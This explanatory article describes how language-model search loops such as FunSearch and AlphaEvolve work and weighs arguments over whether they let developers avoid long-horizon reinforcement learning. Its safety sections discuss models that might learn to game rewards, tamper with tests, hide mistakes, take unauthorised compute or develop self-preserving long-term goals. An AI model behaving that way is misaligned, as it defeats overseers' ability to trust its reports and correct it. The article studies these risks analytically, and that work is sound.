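# Evolutionary search with language models as research automation: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the case for avoiding long-horizon training

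## How a search loop around a language model works

Evolutionary search with language models automates the long trial and error in research, in which someone changes a design, tests it and builds on whatever worked. A program sends a language model some code with a request to improve it. The program then runs the code the model returns, scores the result, and keeps the better versions to use in later requests. The cycle repeats thousands or millions of times, usually without human intervention. Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). FunSearch improved on the best known answers to an old problem in combinatorics, and AlphaEvolve has since found new algorithms and freed up computing capacity in Google's data centers.

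The method suits problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, counting the trucks a loading plan uses takes seconds, but finding the plan that uses the fewest can be too hard for any computer. When a machine can do the checking, the model's wrong answers do little harm because the check rejects them.

Nearly every such system has the same few parts. The outer loop is a fixed, human-written program that picks earlier candidates, prompts the model, runs the tests and stores the results. The language model is the proposer, which generates new candidates. The evaluator is an automated test that runs each candidate and returns one or more numerical scores. A program database holds the scored candidates. The search starts from a seed program, supplied by a person, that works but can be improved. In the basic design, each candidate is a one-shot proposal, meaning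 the model produces it in a single request, with no tools and no memory beyond the prompt.

### From genetic programming to FunSearch

Researchers were evolving computer programs long before language models could write them. In genetic programming, a computer starts with a population of simple programs, runs each one on a task and scores it. It then alters the better ones at random, say by swapping a plus sign for a multiplication sign (a mutation), or splices parts of two programs together (a crossover). It scores the new programs, drops the weakest and repeats the process. The drawback is that a person has to list the permitted alterations for each problem, and writing a good list takes some idea of what the solution will look like.

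FunSearch uses a language model to alter programs. To test how much the model matters, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, built a random mutator for comparison. They gave it a list of arithmetic operations and common numerical functions, and tuned it using FunSearch's best programs. Even so, they kept finding operations that the list lacked. The test task was to construct a combinatorial set with 3,003 members. Two of five runs with the language model built the whole set, using roughly two million programs each. The random mutator always fell at least 240 members short, even after more than 50 million programs. Its results still exceeded what Romera-Paredes and colleagues had expected, and they took this as a sign that the other parts of FunSearch also contribute to its performance.

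The loop starts with an evaluator and a seed program, both supplied by the user. The seed can be trivial, but searches went better when the researchers wrote it as a skeleton, with ordinary code for the parts they already understood and one short function left open for the model to rewrite. FunSearch is best known for its work on the cap set problem in combinatorics. The aim is to collect as many points as possible from a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line. The skeleton goes through the points in order of priority, which the open function sets, and adds each one that does not complete a line. In the seed, that function returns zero for every point, so the search starts with no useful ordering. The evaluator counts the points in the finished collection.

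The proposer was Codey, a Google model for writing code. Its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed during the search, and nobody had tuned it on these problems. Each prompt resembles an unfinished source file. The outer loop draws two earlier versions of the open function, places the weaker first as version 0 and the stronger second as version 1, and then adds the heading of version 2. The model writes the body of version 2. The prompt contains no other information about the search so far.

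The loop samples four completions per prompt. An evaluator runs each one in isolation and discards any program that crashes, exceeds the time or memory limit, or gives an invalid answer. For cap sets, the limits are 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory.

Without a way to keep variety, a search like this tends to fill up with near copies of its first success, and further edits to that program stop producing improvements. FunSearch therefore splits its programs into ten separately evolving populations, called islands, each starting from a copy of the seed. For every prompt, the loop picks an island at random, draws both example programs from it, and adds the resulting programs to the same island. Every four hours, the loop clears the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen remaining island.

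Within an island, the loop groups programs that have identical scores on every test input. It picks a group first, favoring high scores, and then a program from that group, favoring short ones. The chance of picking group *i*, which has score *s_i*, is

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T), where T = T_0 · (1 − (n mod N) / N).

Here *n* is the number of programs on the island, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues set T_0 to 0.1 and N to 30,000. The "temperature" T controls how strongly the choice favors high-scoring groups. At T = 0.1, a group whose score is 0.1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. When T has fallen to 0.05, halfway through a period, the same gap makes it about 7.4 times as likely. T keeps falling until the island has 30,000 programs, then jumps back up, which gives weaker groups another chance. The language model plays no part in this calculation,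 which determines the past programs it will see next.

Running the search is fairly cheap. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that searching through two million programs proposed by an open code model would take two days on 15 GPUs and five ordinary servers and cost $800 to $1,400.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve keeps this design and loosens most of its limits. The user marks the blocks of code that the model may change, which can lie anywhere in a file, and writes an evaluation function that returns a set of named scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, illustrate the cycle with a small image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories. One cycle has six steps:

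1. The outer loop samples a parent from the program database, along with a few "inspirations." The parent is the program to change. The inspirations are other programs that did well, and they serve only as examples.
2. A component called the prompt sampler assembles the prompt. In the illustration it contains an earlier program with 79.6% accuracy, then the parent with 86.2%, each with its scores, and then the formatting rules and the task.
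3. The model replies with a short rationale and a set of edits. Each edit has two halves, an exact copy of a passage in the parent and the text that should replace it. In the illustration one edit enlarges the network from three blocks of layers to six, and another swaps the training routine for a variant that also keeps the network's weights small.
4. The outer loop finds each copied passage in the parent and makes the replacement. This produces a child program.
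5. The evaluator runs the child. Here that means training the enlarged classifier and measuring its accuracy.
6. The database stores the child with its scores, and later cycles can draw it as a parent or an inspiration.

The search-and-replace format lets the model change a few lines of a long file without copying the rest. For very short programs, the user can ask for a complete rewrite instead. Many cycles run in parallel, and each waits only for the results it needs, so the system proposes and tests as many ideas as its budget allows.

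A person still has to set up the problem. AlphaEvolve needs code that already works, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the documentation for the commercial version, warns that users cannot start from a plain-language description. The user also has to supply the scores. In a Google tutorial, the cloud service generates the candidates, and the user's computer runs them and sends back the scores.

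### Keeping the search affordable and varied

Evaluating a candidate may take seconds or require training a neural network. AlphaEvolve therefore allows an evaluation cascade, in which the user orders the tests from easy to hard and a candidate moves on only if it has done well enough so far. Faulty programs then fail on a small early test before they use much compute. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours on one candidate if the evaluator spreads the work over many machines. This shortens the wait for scores, and an edit can build only on candidates that have already been scored. If every evaluation took 100 hours of real time, a month of searching would fit about seven generations.

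The evaluator can also return several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing for several scores often improved the one they cared about most. They tentatively suggest that programs that excel on different measures tend to have different structures, so a prompt that mixes them leads the model to propose more varied programs. A separate model call can grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity.

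AlphaEvolve combines islands with a version of MAP-Elites to store programs. MAP-Elites, a method from Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), sorts candidates into categories that the user defines and keeps the best one in each. Sample settings in the documentation of OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, divide programs into ten levels of length and fifteen of memory use, which makes 150 categories from those two features alone. A long program that needs little memory competes only with programs of similar length and memory use, so a short program with a higher score cannot replace it. The long program stays available as an example and may well lead to a better one.

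A user can add equations, fixed instructions or whole research papers to the prompts, and can list alternative phrasings from which the sampler picks at random. In an extra step called prompt evolution, the model writes instructions and context for the proposer. These are stored in a separate database and evolve alongside the programs.

AlphaEvolve's proposer combined two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2025). Flash was faster and produced most of the proposals, while Pro was stronger and occasionally made suggestions that could move the search forward by a larger step.

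Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | one function | an entire code file |
| Amount of code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Evaluation time | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Model samples | millions | thousands |
| Models | small; larger ones gave no benefit | benefits from the strongest available |
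| Prompt | earlier solutions only | rich context and feedback |
| Scores | one | several |

AlphaEvolve can use long evaluations because it needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. At 100 compute-hours each, evaluating a thousand candidates takes 100,000 compute-hours, and evaluating a million would take 100 million. AlphaEvolve also benefits more from a better model, probably because of its prompt. FunSearch's prompt contained two short functions and a blank to fill in, which gave a stronger model little to work with, whereas AlphaEvolve's can include the problem statement, the relevant literature and the measured results of earlier attempts.

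### A cycle by hand

In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the sizes of later items are known. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Suppose every bin holds 10 and the items are 5, 6, 4 and 5, in that order.

The seed program is First Fit, a standard rule that puts each item into the first bin with enough room. In FunSearch's version of the problem, the open function scores each bin and the skeleton puts the item into the highest-scoring bin. First Fit is then one line of code that scores each bin as minus its position in the row. This assumes that the skeleton considers only bins with enough room and opens a new one when there are none.

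The outer loop sends this function to the model, which proposes changing one line so that a bin's score is minus the space left after the item goes in. This is Best Fit, another standard rule, which always chooses the tightest bin. The evaluator runs both programs on the list.

| Item | First Fit | Best Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | bin 1, leaving 5 | bin 1, leaving 5 |
| 6 | bin 2, leaving 4 | bin 2, leaving 4 |
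| 4 | bin 1, leaving 1 | bin 2, leaving 0 |
| 5 | bin 3, leaving 5 | bin 1, leaving 0 |

The two rules first choose different bins at the third item, a 4. First Fit puts it in bin 1 because bin 1 comes first, and the last item, a 5, then fits in neither bin. Best Fit puts the 4 in bin 2, where it fills the remaining space exactly, and leaves room in bin 1 for the 5. The items add up to 20, so any packing needs at least two bins. Best Fit uses two and First Fit uses three, 50% more than the minimum. The outer loop stores Best Fit with its score, and Best Fit becomes a likely parent for the next round.

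One list is a poor test, though, because the result reverses on the items 5, 6, 1, 4, 4. Best Fit puts the 1 into bin 2, which leaves gaps of 5 and 3, so only one of the two 4s fits and the other needs a third bin. First Fit puts the 1 into bin 1, which leaves two gaps of 4, and finishes with two bins. Both rules average 2.5 bins over the two lists, so an outer loop that compared only averages would have no reason to keep both. FunSearch groups programs by their scores on each input, so the two rules land in different groups and can both appear in the same prompt.

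A model that sees both rules together might propose combining them by using a bin that the item fills exactly, if there is one, and otherwise the bin with the most room. This third rule needs only two bins on either list. Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who started their search from Best Fit, found that several of FunSearch's heuristics used much the same strategy, taking the tightest bin only when the fit was very tight and otherwise leaving more space. To avoid choosing a heuristic that just happened to suit particular lists, they scored candidates on 20 lists of 120 items, picked the winner on fresh lists of 250, and tested it on lists of up to 1,000.

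### Open versions

Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve's design but not its code, and outside programmers built their own versions within days. OpenEvolve, one of these versions, has the same four modules: a prompt sampler, a model mixture, an evaluator pool and a program database. *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026) describes its main selection signal as a combined score between 0 and 1. Programs with higher scores are more likely to guide later proposals. OpenEvolve also includes error messages from a failed run in the next prompt.

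Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* (2025), the developer's introduction to the system, describes a search for a way to place 26 circles of any size in a unit square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The seed, a center circle with two rings around it, reached a sum of about 1.87. A hexagonal arrangement had reached 2.18 by generation 10, and a grid 2.32 by generation 100. The final program used a standard numerical optimizer and reached 2.634, against 2.635 for AlphaEvolve. When progress stalled, the developer enlarged the population, lowered the share of effort spent on the best programs, and rewrote the instructions to suggest optimization techniques. The final program's approach was of that type, so it did not come from the search alone.

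ShinkaEvolve comes from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and aims to waste fewer samples. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, report a better circle packing than AlphaEvolve's after only 150 candidates. One change concerns the choice of parent. Each program gets a weight

w = σ(λ(F − m)) · 1 / (1 + N),

where F is its score, m the median score, N the number of offspring it already has, λ a constant that sets how strongly scores count, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A program with the median score and no offspring has weight 0.5. After nine offspring the weight is 0.05, and the search moves on to material that it has used less. ShinkaEvolve also filters proposals before running them. If the new code is nearly identical to a stored program by a numerical measure of similarity, a language model judges whether the difference means anything.

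Lange and colleagues also let the loop learn which model to call. It keeps a tally of how much each model's proposals have improved on their starting points, and the tally favors models with occasional large gains over models with many small ones. Periodically, another model call condenses recent results into notes, a "scratchpad" added to later prompts.

Other versions of the loop vary in complexity. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system with islands that beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) uses one Python script that keeps a single best program and makes one model call per round, with no islands or program database. OpenEvolve can now send its requests through coding agents such as Claude Code, so a proposal may take more than one model call.

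### What lasts between model calls

A search of this type can run for days, while any single model call is over quickly. Between one call and the next, these things survive:

- the code of the stored programs, which in the cloud version come with links to their parents, as Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* sets out;
- their scores, and in some systems their error messages and other output;
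- any notes that the outer loop keeps, such as AlphaEvolve's evolved instructions or ShinkaEvolve's scratchpad and its tally of models.

Each call to the model starts from the prompt alone, so any reasoning that the outer loop did not store is lost. Records of failed attempts can be lost too. FunSearch discards programs that fail, so nothing stops the model from proposing the same broken idea later. A persistent agent, which is a model that keeps one continuing conversation, uses tools and decides its own next steps, can at least look back at what it has tried.

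An AlphaEvolve-style search does not change the model's weights either. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that the discovery happens entirely while the model is in use. The alternative is test-time training, which updates the model's weights on results from the problem it is working on.

Novikov and colleagues describe research as a prolonged process of "ideation, exploration, backtracking on unpromising hypotheses, experimentation, and validation." The term "long horizon" refers to this long chain of dependent steps, which can take days or months. AlphaEvolve stores much of the chain in its program database. One of its programs for finding faster ways to multiply matrices took 15 successive mutations to emerge, and no single model call had to plan more than its own edit. People still do some of the steps. Experts who worked with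 AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer it toward valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026).

Long-horizon training would instead put the chain inside the model. It is reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in which the reward depends on the outcome of a long sequence of the model's own actions. A model might work on an experiment for two days, take several hundred actions and receive one reward at the end. Training would then make the actions in successful attempts more likely. In the outer loops of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a good score changes the odds that a stored program will appear in a later prompt, but the model that proposes programs does not change. The model is frozen only during the search, however, and its developer may have trained it on long tasks beforehand.

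## Three views on where the long horizon of research should sit

Long-horizon training worries AI safety researchers because a single reward covers everything the model did during a long task. Careful work on an experiment raises the reward, but so might tampering with the test, hiding a mistake, or taking more computing power than the supervisors allowed. Training could therefore teach the model to cheat, and it could also leave the model with long-term goals of its own.

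Search loops may offer a way around this problem, because ordinary code runs the long chain of steps and each model call is brief. People disagree about how far this can go. Some want to keep the long horizon in code wherever possible. Others argue that serious research requires a model that plans toward goals, regardless of how it is trained. A third group argues that people did most of the long-range thinking behind the loops' successes.

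### Keeping the horizon in code

The main statement of this position, Drexler's (2019) *Reframing Superintelligence*, predates the loops. The report, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a collection of services. Each service performs a particular task, such as translating a text or designing a part, and one of the tasks is building new services. Such a collection could automate research, including research on AI, without any single system that has goals for the world at large. In an essay on supervising AI, Ought (2022), the organization behind the research assistant Elicit, similarly proposed breaking long tasks into short steps that people can understand and check.

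Neither was writing about AlphaEvolve. Applied to search loops, their case runs roughly as follows:

1. A reward for the outcome of a long project can teach a model to game the measure of success or to pursue long-range goals of its own.
2. A model built for short, bounded tasks needs no such goals, however capable it is.
3. A fixed program can turn short proposals into a long project by testing them, keeping the best and asking for improvements.
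4. The plan and the memory then consist of files that people can read, and people can replace the proposer without losing them.
5. Developers can therefore automate long research projects without long-horizon training.

Drexler's main contribution is the claim that a bounded task, one with a deadline and a budget, gives an AI system no reason to protect itself or gather resources, even if the task requires superhuman ability. Many arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous rely on "instrumental convergence," the idea that almost any long-range goal provides such reasons. Drexler replies that they depend on a goal of indefinite scope. A perfect translator might need to know a great deal of psychology, history and engineering, but its job ends when it returns the text. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of Drexler's essays that he edited from a summary by the AI model Claude,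 adds that doing a bounded task better means using fewer resources.

Drexler also argues that optimizing a system harder makes it narrower, just as a race car built for speed cannot carry a busload of passengers. If developers penalize wasted computation, a component that spends effort on anything except its task scores worse. Well-optimized parts of an AI development system would therefore have "no spare time to daydream about world domination." This argument is weaker for the proposers in today's loops because they are general-purpose language models, and most of what they can do is unrelated to the edit that AlphaEvolve requests.

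In a later essay, *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) traced the expectation of self-preserving machines to biology. Evolution selects whole organisms by survival, so animals have drives that helped their ancestors survive. AI developers select model weights, designs and training methods for task performance, not for a particular system's survival. Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals. He does not conclude that the results are harmless, because a system selected for pleasing people may please them in damaging ways, as some social media feeds do.

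He also accepts that reinforcement learning in an interactive environment can produce goal-directed or self-preserving behavior, as can training on human writing, much of which is about people who want to survive and gain power. But he doubts that this happens automatically, since training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all. He attributes these risks to particular design choices. If he is right, developers can avoid long-horizon training when they have another way to get the work done, which strengthens the case for search loops.

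#### What the code would do

Drexler's 2019 sketch of an automated engineering department looks a lot like a search loop with extra stages at the front. A conversational program turns a client's wishes into an informal description, and a second component turns that description into formal specifications. The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. New designs go into a shared library for later projects to build on. FunSearch automated generating, scoring and storing with its proposer, evaluator and program database, but people still had to do the first two stages.

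Drexler later adapted the idea to language models under the name "open agency." In an open agency, models generate many plans, most of which are discarded. Other models critique the plans and help choose one, and task-specific agents carry it out in small steps, with schedules and budgets. The table shows Drexler's contrast between a single agent and an open agency alongside the corresponding parts of AlphaEvolve.

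| | Single agent | Open agency | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | inside the agent | in prompts | in the prompt and the evaluator |
| Plans | inside the agent, possibly secret | written out, compared and chosen | no overall plan, only stored programs and fixed rules for picking among them |
| Actions | the agent's own | small steps by task-specific agents | the evaluator runs each program |
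| Control | people face one powerful, possibly deceptive system | independent monitors guide changes of plan | people edit the evaluator, the prompts or the loop |

The model that proposes programs is easy to replace in such a system. ShinkaEvolve switches among several models during one search, and the stored programs remain usable whichever model wrote them. People can also read the record, though they may not know why a program works. Drexler qualifies his own claim that people can interpret the plans, adding "with caveats."

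He also warns that the open agency describes roles, and that a large model of any ability could fill any of them. The design therefore allows a proposer trained on long tasks.

#### Scores and processes

Ought's argument fits search loops less well. Ought distinguishes process-based systems, in which people break a task into understandable steps and supervise the reasoning in each, from outcome-based systems, in which developers optimize the whole system for its final results. Its example of a process is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help someone. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for studies, checks each for relevance, design and bias, discards the poor ones and combines the rest. A reader can trust the conclusion because the steps make sense, without waiting to see what the supplements do.

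Ought prefers such systems for two reasons. First, many important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, making policy or working out how to make AI do what people intend, provide little or no outcome data. Second, outcome measures encourage gaming. A capable enough system will eventually compromise the sensors or corrupt an institution if that becomes the easiest way to raise a score.

AlphaEvolve's steps are short and its memory is readable, as Ought would want. But it selects programs by their scores, and nobody has to approve the reasoning behind them. Ought lists neural architecture search, an automated search for better network designs that closely resembles these loops, as a form of outcome supervision. A loop can therefore exploit flaws in its evaluator even though no training takes place. For example, if the evaluator tests scheduling rules in a simulator with a bug, programs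 that exploit the bug will score highest and the loop will build on them. The damage is easier to contain than in long-horizon training, because the exploit is in a program that people can inspect and the model's weights don't change.

Search loops also don't suit the tasks Ought cared about most, because they need a score. Ought expected AI to advance fastest where feedback is quick, as in holding people's attention or designing toxic molecules, and wanted AI to help with slow, hard-to-measure questions. Search loops could widen the gap in progress between the two kinds of task.

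A commenter on Ought's essay objected that human supervision is scarce and might be better used to specify the outcome than to improve complicated processes. AlphaEvolve's users have done roughly this, since the experts who spent months looking for hidden constraints and scoring rules were improving the measure of success.

#### Which research can a loop safely take over?

Some alignment researchers rank kinds of research by how well anyone can check the results. The easiest to automate safely is work with a clear number to improve, such as making training cheaper. Ordinary science comes next, since experiments eventually expose many errors and human judges have a decent record. The hardest is work that experiments and formal proofs can do little to check, including much of philosophy and forecasting. The ranking does not depend on how deep the thinking is. Relativity was a giant conceptual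 advance, but it is not in the hardest group because experiments and mathematics could test it. By this argument, a fair amount of safety research resembles ordinary science, so tools that automate science could help with safety too.

Critics reply that being able to check each idea is not enough. In brain chemistry, for example, published figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them, include about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the two experiments would probably confirm both numbers. The likely explanation is that the shorter figure measures how fast the chemical leaves the gap between the cells, which the experimenters mistook for reabsorption. Once someone suggests that explanation, an experiment can test it. But when a model raises no objection, no test can establish that it has overlooked nothing.

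The defenders reply that every science has this difficulty, so companies that want AI to do biology or improve AI itself have strong commercial reasons to solve it. But a company that misjudges a performance improvement can try again, whereas a failure to control a very powerful system might be permanent.

#### The pressure to train the whole system

Ought also identified the main practical threat to its proposal, which is that developers can almost always raise a score by training all the parts of a system together to maximize that score. End-to-end training replaced the early structured systems in computer vision and language processing. The equivalent step in a search loop would be to train the proposer on the results of entire searches, which would bring back the long-horizon reward. Ought expected this pressure to ease as process-based systems improved, and thought that a world of largely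 process-based systems, with a little outcome-based optimization, would probably be in good shape.

Drexler concedes that stable, well-understood parts can combine into a system that does unexpected things, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He considers these problems easier to handle than confining a system that rewrites itself. That comparison favors search loops over self-rewriting agents, but most agents that could replace a search loop would not rewrite themselves, and his argument gives less reason to prefer the loop over those.

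### Research needs a model that plans

The opposing argument is partly a reaction to an earlier hope. Some alignment researchers thought of a language model as a simulator, which imitates the people who might have written a text and has no goals itself. They thought that reinforcement learning was what could make it dangerous. Developers who used only a little of it could then build highly capable research assistants that stayed safe. The case for search loops with frozen models has much in common with this idea. At least one researcher who had defended it in public later gave it up, for reasons that come to this:

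1. Valuable research, above all research that goes beyond what people can do, keeps running into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To get past a new obstacle, a researcher has to choose actions because of where they are likely to lead, which takes some internal model of how actions produce results.
3. A system that chooses actions in this way is goal-directed, whatever kind of training produced it.
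4. Any model that can do such research will therefore be goal-directed, and using less reinforcement learning will not prevent this.

The earlier hope looked reasonable because language models became useful before they had much of this ability. On this account, the mistake was to assume that the same would be true of models good enough to do research. The argument also implies that safety researchers can't learn much about which of two equally good research models is more dangerous by comparing how much reinforcement learning each received. Reinforcement learning does tend to make models goal-directed, but any model that is good at research must be able to work toward goals.

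Critics of the simulator idea add that predicting a text can require abilities that its author never used. For example, a web page might show a scrambled code followed by the password it was made from. The author only had to scramble the password and put the code first. A model that predicts the page from beginning to end reaches the code first, so to predict the password it must learn to unscramble the code, which can be much harder than scrambling. The example works only if the scrambling is weak enough for a model to undo. Defenders of the simulator idea have asked for experiments that vary the difficulty and show when models learn to unscramble.

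#### Obstacles without a planner

Search loops are a partial counterexample, because they get past obstacles without a planner. When a program stops improving, the outer loop draws other parent programs and keeps whatever scores better, without working out why progress stopped. AlphaEvolve produced its chain of 15 mutations to a matrix multiplication program this way.

Trial and error can replace foresight in this way only while each trial takes little time and compute. When each test takes days, a poor choice of experiment wastes much of the budget, and a researcher who can predict which experiments will fail is far more useful. The need for a planner may therefore depend as much on the time and compute each experiment takes as on the difficulty of the problem.

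A search loop handles obstacles better than dead ends. Restarting the weakest islands helps FunSearch when one approach has stalled. But every island shares the same skeleton and evaluator, so a search with the wrong skeleton stays stuck until a person changes it. AlphaEvolve can rewrite more of the program, which gives it more ways out, but it cannot detect that its goal is wrong.

#### One goal or many

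A common objection is that the ability to pursue goals is different from the tendency to pursue the same goal everywhere. A model might work hard toward whatever goal a prompt sets, then toward a different goal, or none, in the next call. Research seems to require only the ability to pursue goals. Drexler similarly distinguishes systems that can reason about goals and act on them when asked from organisms whose whole makeup revolves around survival.

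People who think research needs planners reply that a mixture of short-term and long-term goals is unstable. Someone who drops everything at the sight of ice cream gets less done, notices this and tries to change. They argue that a mind that makes long plans has similar reasons to make its goals consistent, and that competent research requires at least some long-term goals.

Both examples involve someone who remembers the earlier lapse. A one-shot proposer has no memory of earlier choices to regret, which removes one source of pressure toward a single goal. The other source is training, which the outer loop cannot change. The reply is therefore strongest against persistent agents and proposers that learned from long tasks. To apply to a frozen model that answers one request at a time, it also needs the claim that becoming good at research already gives a model consistent long-range goals.

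Another view is that AI research need not be superhuman to be useful. Many copies of a model could do ordinary research, each building on the others' results. By one forecast, a leading developer's computers in 2030 could do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months (with a range of 0.4 million to 10 million years). Skeptics doubt that quantity can replace quality. They expect that many junior researchers would make little progress on an instruction as vague as "solve alignment," and that disappointed developers would respond by building a smarter model. Search loops avoid vague instructions only because someone makes the task precise beforehand.

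### How much of the horizon belongs to people

Making the task precise can be the hard part. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, set out how much of FunSearch's work people had done. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was responding to the publicity around FunSearch and not to the debate about long-horizon training. His points bear on that debate all the same:

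1. People choose the problem, and it has to be one with a fast automatic test, scores that register small improvements and a solution that fits the chosen type of program.
2. People write the skeleton, the evaluator and the seed, and a good skeleton is harder to devise than the one function that the model rewrites.
3. FunSearch's model never learns what problem it is working on, so its success says little about its grasp of mathematics.
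4. People interpret the results and decide where to search next.
5. The record of these loops is therefore weak evidence that code can carry the long horizon of research, because people carried much of it.

The first step follows the FunSearch team's account, which lists similar conditions under which the method "works best." Davis suspected that the phrase should read "works at all." The last step extends Davis's argument to the present question.

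Davis and the FunSearch team disagree about which part of a program is hardest to invent. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that a fixed skeleton leaves FunSearch the part that is usually hardest to come up with. Davis thinks inventing a new skeleton is harder and more prone to error, so the model should not be allowed to change the existing one. AlphaEvolve has since weakened his point by evolving entire files, skeleton included, though it still starts from working code and a human-written evaluator.

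To show how little FunSearch requires of its model, Davis imagines replacing the model with an AI of superhuman mathematical ability that could solve the cap set problem if asked. The prompts would be the same as before and would not include that request, so the AI would have no chance to use what it knows. Davis sees no reason to think that FunSearch would work at all with such a model.

A model that does not know which project it is working on is poorly placed to steer that project, which is an advantage for safety. AlphaEvolve used fuller prompts, which improved the model's proposals but removed some of this protection.

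#### Ellenberg's symmetry

Davis's best evidence for the human role comes from the cap set problem. In a grid with *n* dimensions, where *n* is large, the largest cap set has roughly γ^*n* points, for some number γ that nobody knows exactly. Mathematicians had shown that γ is between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower limit to 2.2184. Jordan Ellenberg, a leading expert on the problem and a member of the team, then examined FunSearch's output and saw that it relied on a symmetry nobody had recognized. He used the symmetry to narrow the search, which raised the lower limit to 2.2202, a gain several times as large as the first.

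Davis gives Ellenberg "99.99%" of the credit for this exchange. That seems too generous, because the symmetry was in FunSearch's program before anyone knew of it. But FunSearch could not recognize the symmetry or redesign its search around it. Ellenberg did both, and this was the only point in the project where someone reconsidered the current search and changed its direction.

The episode also supports the people who want to keep the long horizon in code. Davis points out that Ellenberg could find the symmetry only because FunSearch writes programs that people can read. A neural network that produced equally large sets by an opaque process would have given him far less to work with.

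#### What outsiders could not see

In 2024 Davis called FunSearch one of the "most niche and least promising" ways of applying AI to mathematics. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, partly withdrew this judgment because AlphaEvolve had succeeded on a wider range of problems. FunSearch had succeeded on four mathematical problems, whereas AlphaEvolve had improved on known results for thirteen, as well as for variants of matrix multiplication and several practical tasks at Google. Davis accepted that this breadth showed the method could be useful beyond its first few problems.

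Davis's remaining doubts concern the human effort behind the results. AlphaEvolve has many settings, and finding good ones for a new problem may take a lot of experience and experimentation. When he wrote in June 2025, Google DeepMind had not said how many hours people had spent, how many attempts they had made with different settings or how much computing they had used. It had also published the statements of only the 13 mathematical problems where AlphaEvolve set a record, out of more than 50 it tried. Without the failures, outsiders could not tell how much judgment went into each success. Experts' months of work on constraints and scoring rules, which came to light later, suggest that some successes took a lot of it.

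Davis also complained that AlphaEvolve is "in no sense an agent." He argued that an agent acts on the world, as a thermostat does when it turns on the furnace, and that AlphaEvolve is no more an agent than a desk calculator. He meant this as a criticism of Google's marketing, but Drexler's readers could see the lack of agency as an advantage.

Other critics question whether these tasks resemble open-ended research at all. AlphaEvolve improves code that turns computing power into better scores, which language models could already sometimes do. The critics argue that its success there is almost no evidence that models can innovate in fields that have no such code. They also doubt that AI can improve itself this way. If models can make discoveries only on tasks with automatic scores, getting better at those tasks will not teach them to make discoveries without such scores.

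Drexler had already conceded much of this. In 2019 he wrote that automated searches for better AI designs need people to define what to search, and he expected new search spaces and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come." He also expected people's jobs to shift from implementation toward describing tasks and judging results, which fairly describes what AlphaEvolve's users do. He and Davis largely agree on how the work is divided between people and machines, but Drexler attaches far more importance to the machines' part. His later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives a historical reason. Researchers once worked out by hand the formulas for training each family of neural networks. After software took over that routine work, many more people could work on deep learning.

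### The disputed questions

Four questions separate these positions, and experiments can answer at least part of each.

1. How much of research can a program score? Much current AI research consists of varying known techniques and checking whether a number improves, so a loop might automate most of it. Some people expect this to happen and still doubt that such research leads to AI with fully general abilities. The answer also depends on how much human effort it takes to build a good evaluator for a new field. If each one takes experts many months, then automating the search still leaves a large share of the project with people.

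2. Does the search code do real work? If most of the progress comes from the model's first few guesses, then the code carries very little of the horizon. Davis obtained figures for FunSearch's best run on the test set of 3,003 members. The seed fell 1,161 members short, and 840 model calls cut the shortfall to 468. It took 88,548 calls to reach 75 and about 1.7 million to finish. The first 840 calls thus closed about 60% of the gap. The long remainder looks like the result of patient search, but these figures alone cannot rule out that the same number of unconnected samples would have done as well.

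3. Are one-shot proposals enough? People who think research needs a planner should expect persistent agents to pull ahead where experiments are expensive or the whole approach has to change midway. Supporters of search loops should expect many short proposals, with a good record of earlier attempts, to keep up at the same total cost. A tie on cheap, well-scored problems would not settle the matter, since trial and error is at its best there.

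4. Does long-horizon training really stay out? If a frozen proposer owes its skill to earlier training on long tasks, the loop has only moved the risky training to an earlier stage. The cleanest test would run the same loop with two proposers of similar general ability, only one of which had learned from long tasks, and compare the results. A small difference would support keeping the horizon in code. Even then, a proposer that had learned only from short tasks might have picked up long-range aims from human writing or in the course of becoming good at research, which experiments on training with short-sighted rewards can help to check.

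## What the loops have found in mathematics

Many open problems in mathematics involve finding the best object of some kind, such as the largest set of points that avoids a given pattern. Search loops have their longest track record on these problems. That record also helps show how much of research a program can score, because many mathematical questions don't take this form.

### Cap sets

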